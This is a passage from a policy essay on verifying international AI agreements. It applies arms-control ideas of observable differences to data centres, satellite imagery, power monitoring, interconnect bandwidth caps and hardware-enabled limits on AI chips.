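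That protection works only if the commander holds back. If American forces attacked anyway and hit nuclear missiles by mistake, China might conclude that the United States was trying to destroy its deterrent, and feel pressure to use what was left. Clear differences would remove that risk but would also make the conventional missiles safer to attack.

Developing one missile that takes either warhead is much cheaper than developing two, but the nuclear and conventional versions of such a missile may look the same. Every American aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one. In wartime, a government could also disguise nuclear missiles with the vehicles or markings of conventional ones, and an opponent who expected this would stop trusting visible differences when they mattered most. Acton does not expect the major powers to give up weapons of this kind. He thinks it more promising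 for military planners to assume from the start that each side may misread the other's weapons.

The case for openness is strongest for bombers. They use a few well-known bases, and nuclear and conventional B-52Hs are based together at Barksdale, so an enemy who learned which was which would gain little. The case is weakest for mobile missiles, especially in a small arsenal, because they survive by being hard to find. For these missiles, it depends heavily on whether satellites can see the difference. An inspector who examines missiles at a base on an agreed date learns how many of them are nuclear, but a feature visible from orbit also shows where the nuclear ones are each time a satellite passes over.

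## What the outside of an AI data centre reveals about its use

An agreement on AI might have to distinguish two uses of the same building. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it after each batch, often for months. Serving a model, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Both can use the same chips in the same hall, at similar average power. A treaty that limited very large training runs but not serving would need a visible difference between facilities that could do such runs and those that could not, as SALT II did for bombers.

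Proposals differ on which training runs are too large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### What shows from above

Chips sit indoors, but they need electricity from outside and their heat has to be removed. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group sizes data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, lists three features that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans on top stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. The best commercial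 satellites can show the individual fans on a cooling unit.

Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. It estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably missing because the group concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, rather than because it is hidden.

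It now seems that satellites may be able to tell large AI data centres from other data centres, because AI servers draw far more power per rack than ordinary ones. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had thought this unlikely for data centres in general. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, noticed that the north zone had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, and concluded that its buildings were unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

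The missing cooling towers resemble a functionally related observable difference (FROD) that nobody designed. A hall without enough cooling cannot run a full load of AI chips, and analysts can count the towers in satellite images. The owner could add more, but that work would also be visible by satellite. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a timeline of the site, records that one building elsewhere on the campus still lacked several towers in February 2025 and had them by March 2026.

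Satellites can also help show whether a site is running. A turning fan leaves coloured ghost images in some satellite pictures, and a wet cooling tower can give off visible vapour. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) suggests heat as a further sign. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can map heat at a resolution of 3.5 m. A warm roof shows that the computers are working, but not what they are computing.

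FAS found satellite images more useful for following construction than operation. Before the roof goes on, a satellite can photograph the foundations, which may show where the rows of racks will stand. Images can also expose false or careless statements. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and FAS judged that the steelwork was still only nearing completion in August.

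### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI's cooling model rests on the specifications of hundreds of products. It estimates how much heat a cooling unit can remove from the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The power available to the computers then follows:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Cottier and Bye applied the model to the four finished buildings at Horinger that have dense cooling, then used the power estimate to estimate the number of chips. The last row gives the result in H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

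| Step | Result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count the cooling units on four buildings | 286 MW of IT power | About 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value |
| Leave out the building not yet running | About 224 MW | Analysts infer operation from fans, vapour and parked cars |
| Allow for empty racks | 170 MW | The occupancy rate, 76 per cent, is for the surrounding district |
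| Divide by the power each chip needs | About 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips | The type of chip comes from sales estimates |
| Convert to H100s | About 81,000 | The 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 |

The cooling step has had the most testing. One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide. Epoch AI's model uses these figures to estimate a capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. But Epoch AI tuned the model on reference cases, so close agreement on those cases probably overstates its accuracy at a new site. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate.

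Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a larger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. FAS reports estimates of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW.

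Pictures contribute almost nothing to the last three rows of the table. Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from what Huawei was selling, assuming four months between sale and use. If the same 170 MW supplied Nvidia's B200 chips instead, the answer would change greatly. An eight-chip B200 server is rated at about 14.3 kW, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. With Epoch AI's allowance of 14 per cent for other IT equipment, each chip needs

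14.3 kW ÷ 8 × 1.14 ≈ 2.04 kW,

so 170 MW would run about 83,000 of them. Each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, which makes roughly 208,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the estimate for Horinger. American export controls make a hall full of B200s unlikely at a Huawei site, but an analyst knows that from the trade rules, and the buildings would look the same either way.

An estimate of 36,000 to 141,000 is enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than the largest American site, which Cottier and Bye put at about 14 times its capacity. But the range would be too wide to enforce a limit of, say, 100,000 H100s per site.

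### Sites below ten megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre satellites can reliably find draws about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

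There is little evidence for the 10 MW threshold. It comes from one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources. But these results also depend on nobody hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

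Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall studied whether American utilities could find a site with only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one computation. Such a site draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 households. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use that much on average, but most use far less at night, while a training site runs around the clock. In a sample of 796 metered buildings averaging more than 50 kW, only six had a load as steady as a training site's.

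There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at thousands of sites. Parshall estimated that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

The method is weaker against an operator who hides a data centre behind a large factory's electricity meter. Finding those sites would take physical inspections, and in many of Parshall's scenarios the number needed is about the same as the 30,000 a year that the American workplace safety agency carries out. The method also depends on data from the utilities. A government could search its own territory this way, but a rival would have to trust the results or get access to the data, so the method is not a national technical means in the SALT sense.

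### Signs of training

The most promising sign that a large AI data centre is training a model is a rhythm in its power use. In ordinary training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. Serving a model to users produces no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at all times and the mix of work keeps changing. Serving may also use smaller groups of servers working in step, which makes the swings smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

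The rhythm can be strong enough to show up on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of measurements by the American utility Dominion, in which a load repeated about every two and a half seconds. It was at first mistaken for a problem with the grid's stability.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how well an outsider could use this sign. They simulated a data centre whose operator had declared it was only serving models, and looked for a training rhythm in five minutes of readings from a meter on its power supply. With at least two readings a second, their method caught 96 per cent or more of the training runs and raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the honest cases.

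They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The best was to vary the work in each step enough to break up the rhythm. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale trials, training a model to the same standard this way took roughly two to four times as much computing.

The rhythm is therefore closely tied to training and expensive to disguise by changing the work. But the data were simulated, and other machinery with a regular cycle can trigger false alarms. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter would also flatten the rhythm, and the operator might have an innocent reason to install one. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026), for example, proposes on-site storage to protect the grid from these swings. Above all, a satellite cannot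 detect the rhythm. The other side would need permission to install a meter on the site's power cable.

High-capacity links between buildings are another candidate. Operators of conventional training runs prefer to keep all the chips in one building because the chips exchange updates often. When a run outgrows the building, it needs very fast connections to the next one. A company serving a model can place separate copies in separate halls, with little traffic between them. But the cables usually run underground. A satellite image might show workers digging the trench, but not how many fibres they laid or how much data the equipment at each end can send.

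The connection to function is also weakening. In DiLoCo, a training method, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and exchange updates only occasionally. The same draft treaty uses a limit of 25 gigabits per second to decide when chips form one cluster. Parshall simulated this method and found that the limit would barely hinder an evader except at the smallest sites.

A data centre's location is easy to see but is weak evidence of whether it trains models or serves them to users. A company might want to serve models from sites near its users to shorten the wait for an answer, while a training run can go anywhere with cheap power. However, light in a fibre covers 3,000 km in about 15 milliseconds, a delay few people using a chatbot would notice. Epoch AI finds many new American sites clustered near major power lines and fibre networks in the Midwest and South, in locations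 that suit both uses. An operator who wanted a training site to pass for a serving site could also build it near a city.

Backup generators are also visible. A training site can presumably manage with fewer of them, because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, whereas an outage at a site running a service interrupts its users immediately. Epoch AI has noticed that backup capacity is sometimes well below a site's peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. That is consistent with training, but it could also reflect the cost of so many generators, or a service that can move its traffic to another site. Operators can also choose the number freely, because a hall can train models or serve users with many generators or few.

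### Differences a treaty could require

None of these signs would work as a FROD by itself, so a treaty would have to require an observable difference. The most direct requirement is a cap on a site's cooling or power. A cap would limit how fast the site could compute, and therefore how large a training run it could finish in a reasonable time, but it would not distinguish training from serving.

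Whether that works depends on the ceiling for training runs. Parshall calculates that finishing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years would take some 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, including cooling. At the same efficiency, a site capped at 10 MW would need six and a half years. Parshall also estimates that under a treaty no run longer than about two years would be worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. A visible cap of 10 MW would therefore make a run of 10²⁷ FLOP impractical at a single site. Under the strictest proposal, which forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site would reach the ceiling in less than two and a half days. Preventing that would take a cap so low that satellites could not pick out a building running at it.

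Better chips also weaken a cap set in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that between September 2026 and the third quarter of 2028, the site's IT power will grow by two thirds, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity will grow about 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100s. Each megawatt would then do 2.7 times as much computing, so negotiators would have to cut the cap by more than 60 per cent in two years to hold computing constant.

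A cap on the grid connection would not be enough, because an operator can quickly add power without touching the substation. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines to power Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders can therefore count such equipment and hold an owner to a legal limit. But it would be better to cap cooling, because electricity from any source ends up as heat.

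Cooling equipment is not always visible from outside. The standard data centre building of Amazon Web Services (AWS) has no obvious external fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a treaty could not rely on that. It would have to require owners to install cooling equipment of a declared type in the open, and perhaps to exhibit it once so that inspectors could measure each unit's capacity. Otherwise the factor of two in the specifications would leave owners a lot of room to cheat.

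A cap would hinder a company that trains models more than one that only serves them, because serving could be divided among many small halls, while training has traditionally needed its chips together. The cap is functionally related in that sense, but it depends on the halls staying separate. Four 10 MW sites together have more power than Parshall's run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires. If the operator could join them, even with a method like DiLoCo that needs only modest links, capping each site would do little to limit training.

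Negotiators could require a minimum distance between halls or ban high-capacity links between them. Distance is easy to check from orbit but does not stop anyone from laying a cable. A ban on links would restrict the function itself, but a satellite could not confirm compliance, just as it could not confirm the missing wiring in a converted B-52H. Inspectors would have to examine the network equipment, or engineers would have to build the limit into the hardware.

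Roof markings are the cheapest option. A painted number several metres high would be legible in commercial images and let each side match every hall to a declaration. Like the white stripe on a bomber, it would not affect what happens inside. As with the B-52G's strakelets, analysts could trust its presence on a declared training hall more than its absence elsewhere.

| Required feature | Can a satellite see it? | Does it limit very large training runs? | Kind of difference |
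|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outdoor cooling | Yes, if the treaty prescribes visible equipment | Yes, for an isolated site and a high ceiling on FLOP | FROD |
| Cap on power supply | Mostly, if on-site turbines count too | Yes, on the same conditions | FROD, but easier to evade |
| Distance between halls | Yes | No | Externally observable difference (EOD) |
| No high-capacity links | No | Partly | Neither, because it needs inspectors |
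| Roof markings | Yes | No | EOD |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes using satellite and aerial images together with inspections of suspect sites. It also suggests checking data centres against their declared designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could help to rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

SALT II's type rule would be fairly easy to apply to data centres. Every hall with cooling above the cap would count as capable of the largest training runs, whatever its owner said it was for. The rule would cover many large halls that only serve models. A company that wanted an exemption for one of them could not point to any outward feature that set it apart, so it would have to accept a meter on the power cable or inspectors inside the building.

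## Designing AI chips and clusters to be distinguishable

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors inside a large AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. Engineers would have to build a physical difference into the chips, or into the way the chips are connected, in advance.

For a chip or a cluster, a functionally related observable difference (FROD) would be a physical limit that prevents the restricted use, that the other side can check, and that takes a long time to undo. This stretches the SALT II definition, as the wiring of the B-52H did, because a roof hides any such limit from satellites and the other side would have to use an inspector or an instrument to observe it.

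### The A800 and the H800

One company has already redesigned its chips to fall outside a government's limit. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first controls on the sale of high-performance AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

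Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which it could legally sell to China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the export-controlled A100 and H100, except for slower links and, in the H800, weaker performance on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulation.

A year later BIS closed the gap. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the agency believed that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test and kept the threshold for computing speed, which it measures as

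total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and an H100 about 990 trillion. Multiplying the number of trillions by 16, the bit length, gives scores of 4,992 and 15,840. Both are above the threshold, which is 4,800 according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The A800 and H800 compute at the same speed as the A100 and H100, so dropping the bandwidth test was enough to bring them under the rule.

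BIS also added a test of "performance density", which relates a chip's performance to its area. A chip with a total performance of 1,600 or more now falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the test would cover the A800 and H800 and stop companies from matching the power of restricted chips by buying more small ones.

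In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, one of the strongest openly available models of its day, on H800s. The run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026). That is above the strictest ceiling proposed for a treaty, though well below the loosest. The H800s' slower links may have made the run take longer or require more engineering than it would have on H100s, but a treaty that relied on this difference would not have prevented it.

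The slower links were related to the restricted function, but they only hindered it. Nvidia also chose how to comply with the rule, and it had a commercial interest in making the smallest cut that complied. Negotiators who let owners choose their own FRODs, as SALT II did, should expect owners to make the smallest change that qualifies.

Once link speed no longer counted, Nvidia cut computing speed instead. Its next chip for China, the H20, was about one-sixth as powerful as the H200, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By early 2026, the US government had opened the way for H200 sales to approved customers in China.

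The latest rule depends less on the chip. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule restricts sales to data centres that third parties run abroad and adds five countries to those that need licences. The rule also treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them overseas. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name. The same chip in the same hall can therefore be legal for one customer and illegal for another, so no physical feature could show whether a given use is legal.

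### Fixed sets

Nvidia slowed the links between all its export chips equally. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a more selective limit, under which chips could exchange data at full speed within a small group, or "fixed set," but hardly at all with anything outside it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a possible design in which the manufacturer assembles chips into a unit called a pod and authorises each chip to connect only with the others in it. A secure component called a root of trust protects the list of authorised connections. Each chip checks for changes to its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) and for extra chips in the pod. If it finds either, it disables itself.

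A pod of the right size could serve a model to users but could not efficiently join hundreds of other pods to train one. The limit would therefore be closely tied to training, the restricted use.

Repairs are a practical obstacle. According to Rahman, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would have a failure about every 16 days, and a hall with a hundred pods would have six a day. Not every failure means replacing a chip, but the owner would need some way to add a new one to the set, and anyone who wanted to enlarge a pod secretly would try to use the same procedure.

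An alternative is to give each chip a cryptographic identity and a cap on how many other chips it may connect with. A regulator could raise or lower the cap by sending a signed instruction. This would make repairs easier, but it would also allow an owner to defeat the limit by forging one instruction. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes a further weakness in both designs. In ordinary training, pods of chips need to share only their averaged results, so a few compromised devices might be able to link pods that are otherwise intact. An inspector who checked a random sample of chips could easily miss the compromised ones.

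### Moving the limit into the cables

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the fixed set by moving the limit from the chips to the network equipment between pods, so chips already in use could stay as they are. The owner would connect each pod to the rest of the hall through a physical switch with a fast setting and a very slow one. Cameras and visiting inspectors would check the setting.

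Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found bandwidth limits of some kind in five of them, including one by Harack and colleagues (2025).

The approach works because training and serving need to move very different amounts of data. In ordinary training, each pod holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every batch, the pods combine their gradients, which are the numbers that give the size and direction of the adjustment to each of the model's parameters. A model with a trillion parameters has a trillion gradients. At two bytes each, they come to 2 terabytes (TB), and sending them over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes

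2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 16,000 seconds,

or almost four and a half hours. Meta's pods processed a batch for Llama in 6.2 seconds, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the trillion-parameter model took as long, the chips would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Serving a model mostly involves sending text. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a pod of 128 H100s could read about 40,000 tokens (85 kilobytes) a second and write about 8,000 tokens (17 kilobytes) a second. Even the reading would use less than a thousandth of the 1 gigabit link.

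Llama is smaller than the trillion-parameter model and has about 810 gigabytes (GB) of gradients. To exchange them every 6.2 seconds, each pod would need about 131 GB a second in each direction, 1.5 million times the bandwidth it needs to read text. This gap is far larger than any difference between training and serving that can be observed from outside a building.

### Training that synchronises rarely

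The gap narrows if pods exchange less data or exchange it less often. DiLoCo makes the exchanges less frequent. After a set number of batches, each group of chips calculates how its copy of the model has changed since the last exchange. The groups average these changes and use the result to update a shared copy, which each group then continues to train. If they do this every 100 batches, total traffic falls a hundredfold.

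Compression reduces each exchange as well. One method that Scher and Thiergart cite shrinks gradients 117-fold without hurting the result, though only when adapting a model that somebody has already trained. They assumed that a developer could combine a hundredfold saving from each technique. For the trillion-parameter model, that gives:

| How the pods train | Data in each exchange | Computing between exchanges | Time to send at 1 gigabit/s | Time to send at 1 megabit/s |
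|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch | 2 TB | 6.2 seconds | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Exchange every 100 batches, compressed | 20 GB | 620 seconds | 160 seconds | 44 hours |

A cap of 1 gigabit per second would no longer slow the run, because the chips could send 20 GB in the background while they worked on the next hundred batches. A cap of 1 megabit per second would still slow it more than 250-fold, which is why Scher and Thiergart suggested that limit. Standard data-centre links are 400,000 times as fast.

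*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that regulates clusters above 16 H100s, uses its much higher limit of 25 gigabits per second only to help decide which chips form one cluster. Transferring 20 GB at that speed takes about six seconds. Under the draft, chips also form one cluster if they are in the same place or if their owner has networked them to work together.

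When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, researchers had tested methods that exchange updates infrequently only on small models. A model with 150 million parameters did about as well as with ordinary training when updates were exchanged every 500 batches. A model with 1.1 billion did slightly worse with exchanges every 125 batches, and worse still with exchanges every 500. The evidence is stronger now. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets each group train at its own pace while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this method trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

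DeepMind developed the method mainly to cope with broken hardware. When all the chips work in step, one failure can stop them all. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, conventional training that could drop failed sections spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for training in 16 independent groups. Honest companies have a strong commercial reason to adopt methods that also weaken a bandwidth limit, so an inspector who found such software in a data centre could not treat it as a sign of cheating.

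Nobody has publicly shown a run with these methods that is nearly as large as those a treaty would restrict. The largest that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Rahman's simulations, which extrapolate far beyond such results, suggest that developers could exceed every existing or proposed ceiling by spreading a run over many small sites, at considerable extra cost. Those sites would be secret and connected by the ordinary internet, where nobody could enforce a cap. The limit between pods covers only declared halls, so another method, such as tracking chips from the factory, is needed to ensure that few chips are elsewhere.

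Within a declared hall, a pod training Llama with both savings would need 13.1 megabytes a second, about 150 times the 0.085 that a pod reading text needs. That margin is down from 1.5 million. Another hundredfold improvement in training methods would nearly close the gap, but Scher and Thiergart think such an improvement is unlikely. They also point out that the limit could be lowered. Software could probably compress text to less than one bit per token, instead of 17, which would let negotiators tighten it without slowing honest users.

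An owner could also divide the model instead of the data, giving each pod a few layers and passing intermediate results from one pod to the next. This involves much less traffic than exchanging gradients. But in Scher and Thiergart's example, a 1 megabit cap would limit such a run to about 12 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

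At the cap of 1 megabit per second, just loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange updates while the fast setting is on, but at 6.2 seconds a batch they would have gone through nearly 28,000 batches since the last exchange, far more than the 500 in the tests.

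### When training is mostly serving

Reinforcement learning weakens the limit, and a lower cap cannot fix this. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful answers more likely. Producing the attempts is the same computation as answering users, and it can take up most of the computing in a run, especially when the attempts are long.

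A company could therefore have pods with capped links produce the attempts, then send the text to a much smaller group of chips that adjusts the model. The text would pass through the cap as easily as answers to customers do. The cap would slow the company down when it sent the adjusted model back, but the occasional fast setting exists so that operators can load models.

Scher and Thiergart foresaw a version of this problem. They warned that most of the cost of training might one day come from having models generate data for other models to learn from, and that interconnect limits would not prevent such training. Rahman adds that reinforcement learning is easier to spread across separate sites than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

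The limit could still work for a narrower treaty that restricted only large pretraining runs. But if pretraining accounted for only a fraction of what made new models dangerous, inspectors could use the hardware to tell the two kinds of computation apart but not to tell dangerous uses from safe ones, much as American analysts could tell a Backfire from any other bomber but not how its crews would use it.

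### Chips that cannot train

A chip that could serve models but not train them would come closest to the original idea of a FROD. When a model answers a user, data passes through its layers in one direction. Training also requires working backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients. Some chips designed for serving run operations in a fixed order and lack those needed for the backward pass, which probably makes them hard to train on.

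However, their designers left those operations out to save money and had no reason to stop a determined government from working around their absence. Scher and Thiergart expect that a skilled owner could move the missing operations to other chips or approximate them with operations the chip does support. They think it may be extremely difficult, or effectively impossible, to design a chip that stays useless for training as methods improve. Even such a chip could generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

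Inspectors would also have trouble recognising a chip with a circuit left out, because they cannot see the omission by looking at the chip. The two governments could borrow the exhibition procedure from START I. The manufacturer would submit a sample of each type for testing, and inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips in a hall were of a tested type. To do so, they would need some identifying mark and would need to know that the factory had not changed the design under the same name.

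On the other hand, this limit would be very hard to reverse. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so an owner who wanted to train AI models would have to replace the hardware, and monitors could watch for the large shipments this would require. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing such chips would take two years or more, and makers would then need more time to produce enough of them to matter.

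Memory is a cruder physical limit that already exists. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and on most AI chips the manufacturer builds the memory into the same package. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, too little for Llama at full precision, so a hall divided into isolated pods of four chips could not run a model of that size efficiently. The draft treaty counts a cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity or memory. A memory limit would restrict the size of a model in both training and serving.

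### Marks, seals and enclosures

The cheapest mark for a chip is a serial number. Like the decals on Minuteman stages, it helps inspectors compare what they find with a declaration but does not affect what the hardware can do. A cryptographic mark is harder to copy. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a message that proves its identity. But anyone who extracted the key could make another chip, or an ordinary computer, pass for the original.

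Engineers could protect the key and the limits with an enclosure that detects tampering. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo, describes one such design, which is meant to make the device permanently inoperable after any tampering. Inside the enclosure, a separate secure processor would sit next to the AI chip. It could control which other chips the AI chip connects with, or save samples of the AI chip's memory for later checks.

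The secure processor could also issue records of the chip's work. In the scheme in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a developer who claims not to have trained a very large model supplies receipts for everything its data centres have run. None of the receipts may be for training such a model, and together they must add up to the data centres' full capacity, so an undeclared run would leave some capacity unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one of the three proposals without bandwidth limits, uses a similar method. The owner declares whether each job is training or serving, and which parts of memory hold the model and the data. Secured software on the chips enforces the declaration.

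These records give a treaty more flexibility than any fixed limit, since the same chips can do either job. But they are a device's output, not physical differences. A government that relied on them would have to trust the device's design, the factory that made it and every company that supplied a part. Russian inspectors faced a similar problem with the converted B-52H. If the chips came from an American company and the inspectors from China, an explanation from the manufacturer would hardly reassure them. Scher and Thiergart know of little precedent for a fast processor that rival states both trust, although the secure processor can be much slower and simpler than the AI chip it monitors.

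The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) concluded that existing security technologies also have to be hardened before anyone can rely on them against an owner who is trying to defeat them.

### Who could check each feature

| Feature | Visiting inspector | Network tap | The chip itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Can count the chips in a pod, but not see which connections they allow | Can measure traffic leaving the pod | Can report and enforce the limit, if its security holds |
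| Bandwidth cap between pods | Can see the cables and the switch | Can measure the traffic directly | Not needed |
| Inference-only chip | Can identify the type, after tests on a sample | Little help | Can report its type |
| Memory limit | Can count chips of a known type | Little help | Can report its memory |
| Seal or enclosure | Can look for damage | No help | Can disable itself if someone opens it |

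The table has no column for satellites because they could not detect any of these features, but they could still identify the halls worth visiting.

The bandwidth cap needs the least trust because inspectors can check it without relying on information reported by the chips. They can follow the cables by eye or measure the traffic with a network tap, which produces data that both sides understand. But these checks cover only the connections that inspectors know about. An owner might hide a radio transmitter inside a pod, and a link as fast as a mobile phone's would be enough to defeat the limit. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals.

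### Trade secrets, costs and chips already sold

Companies guard their models, data and training methods closely, and governments may regard them as military secrets. An inspector checking interconnect limits would not need to see any of these. A tap could measure how much data leaves a pod without reading it.

Scher and Thiergart expect a bandwidth cap to restrict companies that serve text only slightly, provided that negotiators set it carefully and revise it as methods change. It would restrict picture and video services much more. At 1 megabit per second, a pod of 128 H100s could send out only one 1-megabyte picture every eight seconds. Companies would have to stop offering such services from capped pods or accept closer supervision of the pods that provided them. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this drawback but think it might be acceptable if the danger were great enough.

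Fixed sets and inference-only chips would give their owners less flexibility. Companies now move chips between training and inference as their needs change, and hardware that could do only one would presumably be worth less to them.

The chips already in use are a larger problem for any limit that depends on new hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Rahman found that no current hardware supports fixed sets and that manufacturers could not add them later to chips that lack suitable firmware. The gap would last until today's chips wore out or became obsolete. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total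 have reached China despite American restrictions.

Proponents answer that network equipment can limit existing chips, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have it ready in less than two years. They give a lead time of one to three years for adding secure processors and enclosures to existing servers. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that if all the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors can require any they cannot verify to be switched off. This is reliable, but the owner loses the use of the hardware, so a government with many old chips would have little reason to agree.

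### How quickly an owner could undo the limit

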